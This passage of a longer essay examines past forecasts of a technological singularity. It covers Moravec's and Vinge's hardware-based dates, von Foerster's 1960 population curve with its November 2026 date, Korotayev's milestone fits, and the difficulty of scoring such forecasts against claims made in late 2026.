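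The method also leaves out the computation needed for learning. It compares a brain with a computer running a finished program, but modern AI systems must first train on vast amounts of data. A computer matching Moravec's figure for the brain would need about 32 million years to perform the 10^29 calculations in Forethought's training estimate. Moravec did foresee that factories would train robots on much larger computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful, and then copy the results, but even such a computer would need about 32,000 years.

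Bostrom thought data would be easy to provide because cameras and microphones could give a machine all the sensory input it needed. That is true of raw input, but a developer also needs a method that can learn from it.

A powerful computer can exist before AI researchers can afford to use it. Moravec thought nobody would spend 20 million dollars on a computer to do one person's work when millions of people were available for much less, so he based his date on when brain-scale computing would cost about 1,000 dollars. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer and its use in AI research.

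The worry about budgets had a good historical basis. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Moravec described how AI researchers went from using $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank about as fast as computing became cheaper, so for decades their machines stayed at about a million instructions per second. A forecast based on the price of computing would have predicted enormous progress over that period.

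Budgets later rose, and by the 2020s AI companies were spending far more than 20 million dollars to train a single model. Moravec had compared the cost of the computer with the cost of one worker. But a company can sell copies of a trained model to millions of customers, so it can afford much more computing than he allowed for.

### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Forecasts for the largest computers were fairly accurate. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed within the predicted period of 2004 to 2008. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018, also on schedule. From 1992, the top supercomputer speed took roughly 12 years to increase a thousandfold, slightly less than the 15 years in the calculation above. By 2026, the largest scientific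 supercomputers were still hundreds of times too slow to close a gap of ten orders of magnitude, although clusters built for AI perform many more calculations at lower precision.

Moravec's forecast for cheap computers was partly right. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, released in January 2025 for 999 dollars, performs about 56 trillion standard calculations per second, just over half of Moravec's 100 trillion. It performs more than 100 trillion at the lower precision that AI programs often use. But Moravec also thought a brain's memory was equivalent to 100 million megabytes, because computers had always come with about one megabyte for every million instructions per second. The card has 16,000 megabytes, about one six-thousandth of that.

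Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 also failed on speed. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, about 350 times the card's standard speed. Moravec also extrapolated the falling price of computing, but his estimate for the brain was 200 times lower, which was enough to make his forecast nearly right.

Even the accurate hardware forecasts were little help in predicting AI. When Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's estimate, Bostrom saw no sign of a dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and he still saw none in 2008. The estimate may have been too low, or researchers may have lacked the software, the data or access to the machine. The date of hardware parity doesn't show which explanation is right.

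### Yudkowsky's changing dates

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its date of 2021 came from a hardware-parity calculation, and he added that he would like the singularity to come sooner. Within a few years he was predicting much earlier dates.

In a 2001 message, Yudkowsky gave several reasons for changing his mind. He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain must use an enormous number of them in parallel to do work that a faster processor could do more efficiently. With the two-year doubling time in his essay, hardware would reach the lower estimate 20 to 27 years sooner. He also thought nanotechnology was advancing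 faster than he had expected.

His last reason was that he had stopped asking how ridiculous it was to imagine ever collecting a pension, and had started asking when he would have to do something to finish it before the Singularity. A sensible answer to the second question is earlier than the most likely date, because the Singularity could come sooner than that.

*The Plan to Singularity* also set a target date. Yudkowsky wanted to build a self-improving AI before anyone could use nanotechnology to destroy humanity. He chose 2010 as the probable deadline and thought 2005 would be better, but wrote that this was "not the most likely date". When he announced the plan in January 2000, he again called 2010 a target and made it conditional on starting soon. Listing 2010 as his forecast for the Singularity therefore mistakes a project deadline for a prediction.

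In 2001, Yudkowsky guessed that his team's AI would begin its final stage of self-improvement between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, according to a quotation in Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed AI forecasts. That did not happen. He has since described everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as completely obsolete.

### What Vinge later said about his window

Vinge gave fixed years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous 30 years promising such things within 30 years. A fixed year keeps a forecast from being postponed indefinitely, as "30 years from now" can be. The abstract of the same essay still used a relative date, saying that within thirty years, or by 2023, people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. People could have the means before they created it, so his forecast period did not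 end in 2023.

In notes he added to the essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that the window still seemed reasonable. He now thought the strongest argument against a Singularity was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-seriously proposed a law that the best possible performance of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's performance. If hardware performance doubled every 18 months, software would improve by the same fixed amount each time, and a thousandfold gain in hardware would bring only ten such improvements.

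To see whether this was happening, Vinge suggested watching progress on large software projects and the use of ideas from biology in systems with many parallel processors. The second trend was a good choice, because the leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain, that run on thousands of chips.

Vinge (2010) kept the same dates in *The Technological Singularity*, five years into the forecast window. He called the Singularity the most likely outcome for the relatively near future, barring a catastrophe. The largest computers had passed 10^15 calculations per second, which he thought kept them on track with Moravec's forecast. But this was evidence about hardware, and it did not resolve the worry about software he had raised seven years earlier.

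He also argued that the Singularity was likely because so many different projects might lead to it. If four routes each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success by 2030, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76 per cent. But Vinge's routes all depend on better hardware. Three depend on it directly, and in 2003 he added that the fourth, biological enhancement, does so indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would be set back together, so having several routes supports his window less than this calculation suggests.

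## Dates from curves fitted to history

Some forecasters fit a curve to data covering centuries, or even billions of years, and calculate when the curve would reach infinity. Unlike hardware forecasts, which estimate when computers will match a brain, these forecasts hardly involve computers. Several of the dates fall between 2025 and 2030. The best known, Friday 13 November 2026, has now passed.

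### The population equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, calculated that date from the growth of the world's population, without considering machine intelligence. Most population models of their day assumed that crowding slows growth because animals compete for food, which leads to logistic growth. This works well for fruit flies in milk bottles, but von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hazards and would grow faster per person.

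In the simplest version, growth per person is proportional to the number of people, N. Total growth is then

dN/dt = kN²

which is the hyperbolic law with p = 2. The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/N instead of N. The rate of change of 1/N is −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −k. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero at some date t*. At an earlier time t it equals k(t* − t), which gives

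N = C/(t* − t)

where C is 1/k. As t approaches t*, the population rises without limit.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that looked like copies of others. They also allowed the power of (t* − t) to differ from 1. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power is so close to 1 that the simple version is nearly exact, and the curve typically misses the estimates by about 7 per cent. At any moment, the next doubling takes about half the time left before t*. Counting from 1960, the doublings last about 34 years, then 17, then 8. (The paper prints 0.445 of the remaining time, but its own formula gives 0.503.)

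The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, far too wide to pick out a particular day. The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026, and the 13th of that month would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, interprets the choice of day as a joke.

The paper offered a serious argument that the date was reliable. Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using only the population figures of their own time. This is evidence that growth had followed the curve for a long time, but not that it would continue to. The curve certainly fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

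Von Foerster and colleagues were warning more than forecasting. They wrote that the population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They expected technology to provide enough food, so people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. To prevent this, they wanted a "peoplo-stat", a way to hold the population steady by roughly halving the birth rate.

### How the population left the curve

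The table compares the fitted curve with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year. The figure for 2026 is the projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| Year | Fitted curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion |

For 30 years the curve predicted world population remarkably well. In an essay published in *Science* in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote that it was more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which kept underestimating growth, as Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports. Two years after the paper appeared, Harold Dorn had written that its forecast would be proved unreliable in record time, according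 to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026).

The margin of error can't explain the curve's later failure. With t* moved to 2032, the latest year the margin allows, and the other constants unchanged, the curve still gives 31 billion people for 2026.

Accounts differ on when the population stopped following the curve. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the curve in 1994. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, dates the change to the early 1970s.

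These dates are compatible, because growth slowed long before the population fell below the curve. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s. Growth was then faster than the curve predicted, and by 1975 the population was about 12 per cent above it. But growth on the curve keeps accelerating, from 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 to 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 16 per cent in 2020. Actual growth fell below the curve's rate in the 1970s, though the population stayed above the curve for another 20 years.

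UA.News also calls the model exponential, which makes it sound much less extreme than it was. Exponential growth of 2 per cent a year from 1960 would have produced about 11 billion people by 2026.

Population growth slowed mainly because people had fewer children. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian news agency APA, as quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung, that the great acceleration of recent centuries came mostly from falling death rates, especially among children. Once few children died, that source of growth was largely used up. Surveys in almost every country find that people want about two children. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. That is roughly the cut von Foerster and colleagues had asked for, and it happened mostly without the "peoplo-stat" they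 proposed to control population. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Critics could have seen in 1960 that the curve had to fail before its final date. A population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, as demographers pointed out at the time. Carter (2011), in *Hominid evolution*, gives a stricter limit, based on a population's size divided by its yearly growth. If this ratio is much less than the length of a generation, about 20 years, people would have to reproduce faster than they biologically can. On the curve, the ratio is almost the same as the time left before t*, so the curve reaches the limit around 2007.

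Carter nevertheless wrote in 2011 that no significant deviation from the formula was clearly visible yet. By then the fitted curve gave nearly 12 billion people, and there were about 7 billion. He was interested in orders of magnitude over hundreds of thousands of years, where an error of this size is easy to overlook, but it is very large for someone trying to date an event to within a few years.

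Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound but von Foerster and colleagues mistook temporary conditions for a permanent law. Someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. He is similarly cautious about AI, and thinks present rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration. Ediev is less critical of the model and thinks it may have captured a real feedback loop, in which more people produced more knowledge, which helped more people survive. Such a loop can operate for centuries and still end before the date when the equation predicts an infinite population.

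### Milestones since the Milky Way

Other forecasters have applied the same kind of curve to the history of the universe. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* charts 27 milestones compiled by the forecaster Theodore Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The gaps between them shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil called this pattern exponential and did not calculate a date from it.

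Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-term social change in Moscow, did the calculation in Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He published it again, with revisions, in 2025. He first converted each gap into a rate. Life began 4 billion years ago in Modis's list, and complex cells came 2 billion years later, so the rate at that point is one milestone per 2 billion years. Korotayev then looked for the formula and the final date that best matched all the rates. The result was

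y = 2.054/x^1.003

where y is the number of milestones per year and x is the number of years remaining before 2029. The fit has an R² of 0.9989. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, and 1 would be perfect. The best exponential manages only 0.28, so if the milestones follow any simple law, it is hyperbolic.

Because the power is so close to 1, the formula implies that milestones come about ten times as often whenever the time left until 2029 shrinks tenfold. They should come about once every thousand years when 2,000 years remain, and about once a century when 200 years remain. The formula's rate becomes infinite in 2029.

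The Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who did not know about Modis's list, had made a similar one with 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Korotayev's method gives y = 1.886/x^1.01 for this list, with an R² of 0.9991 and a final date of 2027. The two lists have no source in common, and the origin of life is the only entry with the same date and much the same name in both. Both formulas also resemble von Foerster's, with nearly the same power and date. Korotayev concluded that a simple law had governed the development of complexity on Earth for about four billion years.

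His best evidence for this is that the lists were independent. He had doubted such lists, and still has many complaints about the choice of milestones and their dates. He says he took them seriously only when two such different lists gave almost the same formula.

### How a list can produce the fit

A hyperbola with a power of 1 appears whenever each milestone is a fixed number of times closer to the final date than the one before. Suppose that number is q. A milestone x years before the end is followed by one x/q years before it, so the gap is x(1 − 1/q) and the rate is

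y = q/((q − 1)x)

If q is 2, the rate is 2/x. Korotayev's 2.054 corresponds to a q of about 1.95, so each milestone in Modis's list is, on average, about half as far from 2029 as the one before.

Real acceleration would produce this pattern, but so could the way people remember and record the past. Historians know far more about the last century than about any century in the Stone Age, and geologists know less still about life two billion years ago. Someone who divides all of history into chapters of similar importance will therefore tend to give recent times shorter chapters. The lists could agree because both authors thought this way, even though they read different books. Standard divisions of the past, such as geological eras and the Stone Age, would also influence both.

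Modis's entries leave a lot of room for such choices. His milestone for 1950 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. If he had listed the transistor of 1947 and Sputnik of 1957 separately, the ten-year gap alone would have implied a final date of about 1968. An entry for 430 million years ago combines the appearance of many kinds of animals with the first trees, reptiles and insects, which took much longer to appear than the events in the 1950 entry. Modis could have divided that entry too, but the method has no rule for how finely to divide entries.

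An R² close to 1 is also less impressive here than it would be in most studies. Korotayev's rates range over a factor of more than 100 million, so the formula can make large errors and still account for nearly all the variation. For example, it predicts a gap of about 1.1 million years after the milestone that includes the first stone tools, but the gap in Modis's list is 1.6 million years.

The date has even less support, because it depends on only a few milestones. Changing it from 2029 to 2100 adds 71 years to x for every entry, which makes no practical difference for the domestication of fire, 325,000 years ago, but a large one for the Industrial Revolution. With Korotayev's constant and a power of 1, each gap implies a final date equal to the year in which the gap begins plus 2.054 times its length. The table shows the final dates implied by the last four gaps, using Modis's dates for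 the milestones.

| Gap begins with | Year | Length of gap | Implied final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing and the Renaissance | 1461 | 314 years | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 years | 2032 |
| Modern physics, cars and aeroplanes | 1900 | 50 years | 2003 |
| DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 years | 2042 |

These dates span more than a century, and 2029 is a compromise among them. Repeating the fit with a different final date hardly changes its quality. R² is still about 0.9989 with Kurzweil's 2045 in place of 2029, and about 0.9984 with 2100. The milestones are therefore good evidence that the list has a hyperbolic shape but very poor evidence for any particular year.

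### What Korotayev takes the date to mean

Korotayev reads the date, 2027 or 2029, as a sign of an inflection after which development slows over the long term. He does not expect anything to become infinite then. His main reason is that the population curve has the same form as his formula for milestones and nearly the same final date, yet population stopped following it in the early 1970s and its growth has since looked more and more logistic. He finds a similar change in the growth of the world economy after 1973, and cites others' work suggesting that science and technology are slowing too.

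Korotayev's reading of 2029 as an inflection point is more believable than an explosion, but it doesn't follow from the fit, because a hyperbola has no inflection point. He needs separate evidence that growth has slowed, and that evidence puts the change in the 1970s, several decades before his date. If that is right, it is unclear what the 2029 date adds.

He repeated the argument in Korotayev (2020), *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. But according to the abstract of a 2025 article he wrote in Russian with Akaev and Ilyin, the probability is "close to one" that human-level AI will arrive by 2027 to 2029, and with it the start of an era of technological singularity. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since human-level AI could arrive while development as a whole slowed down. But his earlier analysis gave no reason to expect AI in those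 years, because a curve fitted to past events such as the appearance of stone tools and flowering plants can't show when AI will reach human level.

### Whether the dates converge

Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, has claimed that hyperbolic models of history converge on 2025 to 2030. Agreement among many independent data sets would be a better argument than any single fit, because the date from one list may be an accident of how somebody compiled it.

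Korotayev also lists several earlier calculations, which agree much less. In 1909, the American historian Henry Adams published two dates, 1921 and 2025. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, got 1981 from a series of evolutionary stages. Panov got 2004 from his own list, 23 years earlier than the date Korotayev got from the same list. In 1976, Rein Taagepera used figures for world economic output to get about 2005, and Korotayev and his colleagues later confirmed that date with newer figures.

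Some fits give later dates. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-Time Singularity in the Dynamics of the World Population, Economic and Financial Indices*, studied both population and economic growth and got 2052, give or take ten years. They noted that population growth had already peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the change to a new kind of growth had begun. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model includes random shocks, so it produces a range of possible dates, with a median of 2047.

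In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted the population curve with figures up to 2023 and got a date of 2030.

| Calculation | Data | Final date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Periods of human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 2026.87, ± 5.5 years |
| Taagepera | World economic output | About 2005 |
| Grinchenko | Evolutionary stages | 1981 |
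| Johansen and Sornette | Population and world economic output | 2052, ± 10 years |
| Panov | Panov's list | 2004 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |
| Roodman | World economic output | 2047 (median) |
| Yakovenko | Population | 2030 |

Five of the eleven dates fall in Turchin's range, but they are not all independent. Von Foerster and Yakovenko both used world population, and Korotayev applied one method to both lists of milestones. Only one of Adams's two answers falls in the range. Johansen and Sornette also used population, but their range starts 12 years after Turchin's ends. The two results from Panov's list show that the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of data. Korotayev says that the close agreement around 2027 involves a large element of coincidence.

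Some of the calculated dates are also suspiciously close to when people calculated them. One of Adams's answers was 12 years in the future, and Panov first presented his result in 2003, a year before his final date. One would expect this if authors record recent events in more detail than distant ones. That explanation doesn't apply to population, where researchers use estimates instead of choosing milestones. Population also gives the clearest example of a hyperbola that stopped fitting the data.

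Yakovenko's refit also conflicts with the idea that one law has operated throughout history. He finds that population at first grew exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every 3,000 years. Growth then gradually sped up and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a different method and also dates the start of the world economy's growth spiral to about 1700. If hyperbolic growth lasted from about 1700 to the 1970s, that unusual period of less than three centuries is a poor basis for claims about the last four billion years.

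### Two curves through the same data

The dates above assume that the hyperbola is the right kind of curve. Makarenko's paper on digital data is a useful test of how much a close fit supports that assumption, because its forecasts can now be checked. He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to the amount of digital data produced each year from 2006 to 2012. He was writing in 2011, so the figures for the last years were projections. Both curves fit almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.9997 for the exponential and 0.9999 for the logistic.

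The curves separate soon afterwards. The table gives their values in zettabytes (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes) beside figures from the market research company IDC.

| Year | Makarenko's exponential | Makarenko's logistic | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 64 | 12 | 64.2 |
| 2025 | 479 | Just below its ceiling of 13.2 | 175 (forecast made in 2018) |

The exponential was almost exactly right for 2020, while the logistic was too low by a factor of five despite its better correlation. For 2025, the exponential was far too high. IDC's later forecasts for that year were somewhat higher than 175 zettabytes, but still less than half of 479.

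The comparison is fair only if all the figures count the same thing. IDC's figures for 2020 and 2025 cover all data created, captured or copied during a year. Its series from the time of Makarenko's paper used nearly the same definition, and his numbers are about the same size. None of these figures measures how much data the world keeps. IDC estimated that less than 2 per cent of the new data from 2020 was kept into 2021. IDC calculates its figures from a model of devices and how people use them, and it has updated that model over the years. The exponential's success in 2020 may therefore be partly luck, but small changes in counting cannot explain an error by a factor of five.

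Makarenko was right that growth would slow, but badly wrong about when it would slow and how high the total would be by then. IDC put the total for 2012 at 2.8 zettabytes, so growth averaged about 48 per cent a year up to 2020. The forecast for 2025 implies about 22 per cent a year after that.

The logistic curve's better correlation was no reason to trust it, because an exponential is just a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling. Allowing a finite ceiling can only improve the fit or leave it unchanged. In 2012 the total was about a fifth of Makarenko's ceiling, so he had to infer the ceiling from a very slight bend in seven data points, some of them projections. A small error in one of those projections could have changed the ceiling a lot.

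Even a perfect forecast of data volumes would give little information about a singularity. Most of the data is copies, video and temporary files, and the world could produce any amount of it without a superhuman mind. Makarenko's curves are useful mainly because they show how widely two excellent fits can diverge only eight years after the data ends.

### Milestones and AI as S-curves

Modis, who compiled the milestones in Kurzweil's chart, thinks they follow a logistic curve. Korotayev reports that Modis believes complexity grew fastest around 2000 and has grown more slowly since. A logistic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, so the gaps between milestones would now start to lengthen roughly as they once shortened. Korotayev's formula, fitted to the same list, would instead give infinitely many milestones by 2029 if taken literally.

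Events after the list ends do not settle the choice between them, because neither Modis nor Kurzweil gave a rule strict enough to decide what counts as a milestone. Modis's last milestone is in 1995. From there, Korotayev's formula puts the next ones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. An enthusiast could assign the success of deep learning in image recognition to 2012 and large language models to 2020, then find something suitable for the other dates. A sceptic could say that all of these belong to one milestone, the arrival of useful AI, and that the gaps are getting longer.

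Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the logistic idea to AI itself in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They modelled AI's history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology, fitted the model to historical statistics on AI, and checked it against other data, including the number of AI papers. In their results, the current wave, based on deep learning, grew fastest around 2024. They expect it to decline around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and they conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

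Adding logistic curves together is a sensible way to describe technologies that replace one another. Vacuum tubes reached their limits, for example, but computing continued to improve with transistors. However, the future total depends on curves that have not started yet. Suppose a new curve starts every ten years and levels off twice as high as the last. The total then grows roughly exponentially for as long as new curves keep starting. If the intervals between them also keep shrinking, the total can look hyperbolic.

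The forecast by Jin and colleagues therefore depends on no breakthrough occurring, and their curves can't be used to estimate how likely that is. The number of papers is also a weak measure of what AI can do. Researchers might publish fewer papers because they have run out of ideas, or because companies have started to keep their best results secret. A singularity driven by AI that does its own research might not show up in the number of papers at all.

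## Why the dates are hard to score

Von Foerster's date of 13 November 2026 was easy to score because statisticians agree on how to count people. Nine days after it passed, Elon Musk announced that the Singularity had arrived, but nobody had a comparable way to check his claim. Most forecasts of a singularity also lack an agreed test.

### Has it already happened?

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Musk responded on X two days later, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was answering a joke about the hypothesis, and that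 he named no model and gave no evidence.

Musk had made a similar claim in January. In July, after OpenAI's head Sam Altman had also talked about the singularity on a podcast, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives making such claims had defined the word. His objection also applies to Musk's November post, where Musk didn't define it either.

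The singularity has many definitions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories. Musk's claim can be tested against the definitions of Good, Vinge and Kurzweil.

Good's definition requires a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work, including AI research. Marcus tested current AI against ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier, and by his count it could do at most two. The proof came after that test, but it is only one very hard task. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on the same day as Musk that superintelligence "is arriving". But even he put the automation of all AI research in the future, writing that models are "clearly going to be" intelligent enough to do it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*).

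Vinge's definition, under which the old models of the future stop working, is harder to apply. Alpöge published the proof as about 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Tesla Mag's *« La superintelligence arrive »* (2026) reports that a version in ordinary language would fill more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge admits he hasn't yet mastered all of it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. Vinge expected minds greater than ours to produce this kind of result, one that is correct but that no human understands.

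But it is one result in one field, and Vinge didn't say how much of the world has to become unpredictable. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) points out that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. It concludes that this is not yet a "post-human Singularity" but that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". It is hard to tell from this whether a forecast of a singularity in 2026 would have been right.

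Kurzweil's definition gives the clearest answer, because people have not merged with their technology.

So Musk's claim fails under Good's and Kurzweil's definitions and is doubtful under Vinge's. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, applied a different test, replying to Musk that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader's reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. It is also debatable whether driving counts as intellectual work. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) uses a much looser definition, AI "with intellect beyond human capability", which Deep Blue met in 1997 if surpassing humans in one field, in its case chess, is enough.

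Even the proof could be judged by different standards. On 21 November the Lean community declared itself fully confident in it after running it through several independent checking programs, but two days later Giella wrote that nobody had checked it. Computers had checked every step, but mathematicians had not yet read the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A bet that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 could therefore be won or lost depending on whose judgement it relied on. A forecast of the Singularity is harder to score because the Singularity, unlike the hypothesis, has no exact definition.

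### One forecast with three deadlines

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he didn't give a probability. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, his forecast will be a serious failure if he meant that a later arrival had a 1 per cent chance, but an ordinary miss if he meant 20 per cent. Good's "more likely than not" is similarly imprecise. It covers both 51 per cent and 99 per cent, and the lack of such a machine by the end of the twentieth century would be a serious failure only if he meant something close to 99.

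Comparing many forecasts requires reducing them to a common form, which can change them a lot. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each forecast to a single year. If a forecast was a range, they took the midpoint and rounded down, which turns Vinge's window into 2017.

*Vernor Vinge*, an entry in the archive Boys Who Cried AI, marks Vinge's forecast as closed in 2023, based on the words "within thirty years" in his essay's abstract. It doesn't mention the window to 2030. Depending on the reader, then, the same forecast expired in 2017, expired in 2023 or has not expired.

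The abstract's forecast covers only the means to create a superhuman mind, and people may not be able to tell when they have them. If somebody built a superhuman mind in 2028 with chips and methods that already existed in 2023, the forecast would turn out to have been right. The abstract's next forecast, that the human era will end "shortly after", has no deadline.

An archive of failures also can't show how often forecasters fail, any more than a list of plane crashes shows how dangerous flying is.

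### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of superintelligence can affect the event it predicts, because it reaches people who can speed up or slow down development. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a coming transformation puts competitors under pressure to get there first. That pressure may help make the forecast come true.

Meta is both forecasting superintelligence and spending money to build it. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January 2026 that 2026 would be a big year for delivering "personal superintelligence". By October the company had raised the lower end of its planned spending for the year from $115 billion to $135 billion, largely because of AI infrastructure. It might have spent the money anyway, so we can't tell from the increase how much the expectation contributed to it.

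A forecast can also help prevent what it describes. After his post caused alarm, Wang wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. If warnings like his led governments to halt the most advanced work, and no superintelligence appeared, scorers would probably count the warnings as failed forecasts even though they had achieved their purpose.

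Forecasters could avoid this by giving separate probabilities for different policies. Suppose somebody thinks that superintelligence by 2035 has a 60 per cent chance without government limits and a 10 per cent chance with them, and that limits have a 30 per cent chance of being adopted. The overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

If governments adopt limits and no singularity occurs by 2035, it is fair to score the forecaster on the 10 per cent given for that case, not on the overall 45 per cent. The 60 per cent given for the case without limits remains untested, and the forecaster could have put almost any number there without changing the score.

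### Scoring Vinge against a rival

Vinge gave no percentages, so anyone scoring him has to supply them. If "surprised" means a 5 per cent chance on each side, his forecast is 5 per cent before 2005, 90 per cent in the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, and 5 per cent later or never. If the 90 per cent is spread evenly, each year gets 90/26, or about 3.5 per cent. This example also assumes that 2026 ends without a Singularity.

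The probability that remains is then the share for the last four years plus the share for the time after 2030:

4 × 90/26 + 5 = 18.8%

Of this remainder, 73 per cent falls in the years 2027 to 2030. Someone who fully believed this version of the forecast should therefore still expect a Singularity by 2030, even though 22 years of the window have passed without one.

Judging whether Vinge's forecast is credible requires comparing it with another. A rival forecaster might give the singularity a 1 per cent chance of happening in each year from 1993 on, provided it hasn't happened yet. The rival's probability of no singularity through 2026 is 0.99 to the power of 34, or 71.1 per cent, while Vinge's is 18.8 per cent. The absence of a singularity so far therefore favours the rival by 71.1/18.8, or about 3.8 to 1. If there is still none through 2030, the probabilities fall to 68.3 per cent and 5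 per cent, and the ratio rises to about 13.7 to 1.

How likely each forecaster is to be right depends on both these ratios and how credible the forecaster was at the start. Someone who in 1993 considered Vinge's version twice as likely as the rival's, and considered no others, should now give Vinge's a probability of about 35 per cent. If 2030 passes without a singularity, that would fall to 13 per cent.

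As long as no Singularity happens, the evidence favours whichever forecaster thought it least likely by that date. If none has come by the end of 2030, a sceptic who said it never would will be favoured over Vinge by 20 to 1, a higher ratio than the rival's. But a Singularity at any time would refute the sceptic completely. If it came in 2028, it would favour Vinge over the rival by about 4.9 to 1, because he gave that year 3.5 per cent and the rival only 0.7.

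The result also depends on how the probability is spread across the window, which Vinge never specified. In the table, the "peak" version puts the most probability in the middle of the window, and the "rising" version gives each year more probability than the year before.

| Reading of Vinge's window | Probability left after 2026 | Part of it that falls by 2030 | Ratio for the rival, end of 2026 | Ratio for the rival, end of 2030 |
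|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 5% on each side | 18.8% | 73% | 3.8 | 13.7 |
| Peak, 5% on each side | 9.9% | 50% | 7.1 | 13.7 |
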